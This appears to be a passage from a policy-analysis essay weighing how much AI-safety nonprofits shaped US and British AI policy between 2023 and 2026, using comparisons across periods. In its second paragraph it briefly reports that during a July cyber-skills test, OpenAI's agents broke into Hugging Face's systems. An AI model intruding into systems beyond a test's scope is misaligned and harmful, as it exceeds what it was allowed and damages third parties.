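By the end of September, President Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits six companies (Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's xAI) to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

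AI agents caused trouble between May and September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR (2026), formerly ARC Evals, was one of the outside groups that investigated, and it counted about 700 agents taking part. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, and Altman and Musk endorsed his call.

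The president, his party and the nonprofits' resources were roughly constant over those four months. The incidents and the labs' united front were new, but the incidents probably helped to produce the united front, so we can't tell from this episode how much each contributed. It does suggest that a visible accident can do in weeks what polls and open letters had failed to do in May. No such accident happened in 2023, so governments had to be moved by fear of what might happen, and people whose job was to describe those dangers could have had more influence.

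| Comparison | What stayed roughly the same | What changed together |
|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023, and SB 1047, 2024 | Governing party, public concern | Labs' position, binding force, level of government |
| US policy before and after January 2025 | Public concern | Party, labs' position, advocates' resources and standing |
| Britain in 2023 and 2025 | The testing institute | Party, American attitudes, the purpose of the summits |
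| US policy in May and September 2026 | President, party, advocates' resources | Incidents, labs' position |

### Does later reversal count against earlier influence?

The easy collapse of 2023's AI policy doesn't show that nonprofits had little influence on it, as their critics sometimes argue. A nonprofit can be the reason a clause was adopted in October 2023 even if an election led to its removal in January 2025.

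The revocation also does little to show which explanation is right. A new president with different staff would be expected to undo the policy just as quickly whether the nonprofits had persuaded Biden's staff or the staff had acted alone. In Van Evera's terms, the revocation is a straw in the wind at most. It does count against one strong claim, which few of the nonprofits made, that they had changed the politics of AI so thoroughly that any administration would have had to follow them.

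The same caution applies to the parts that lasted. Kahn reports that officials from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies spent the spring of 2026 arguing over who should test new models. In 2022 hardly anyone in Washington would have fought for that job. Perhaps the nonprofits and the labs introduced the idea of testing there, and it outlasted the order that included it. Or perhaps Mythos would have made any security agency want to test models, even if no one had suggested it three years before.
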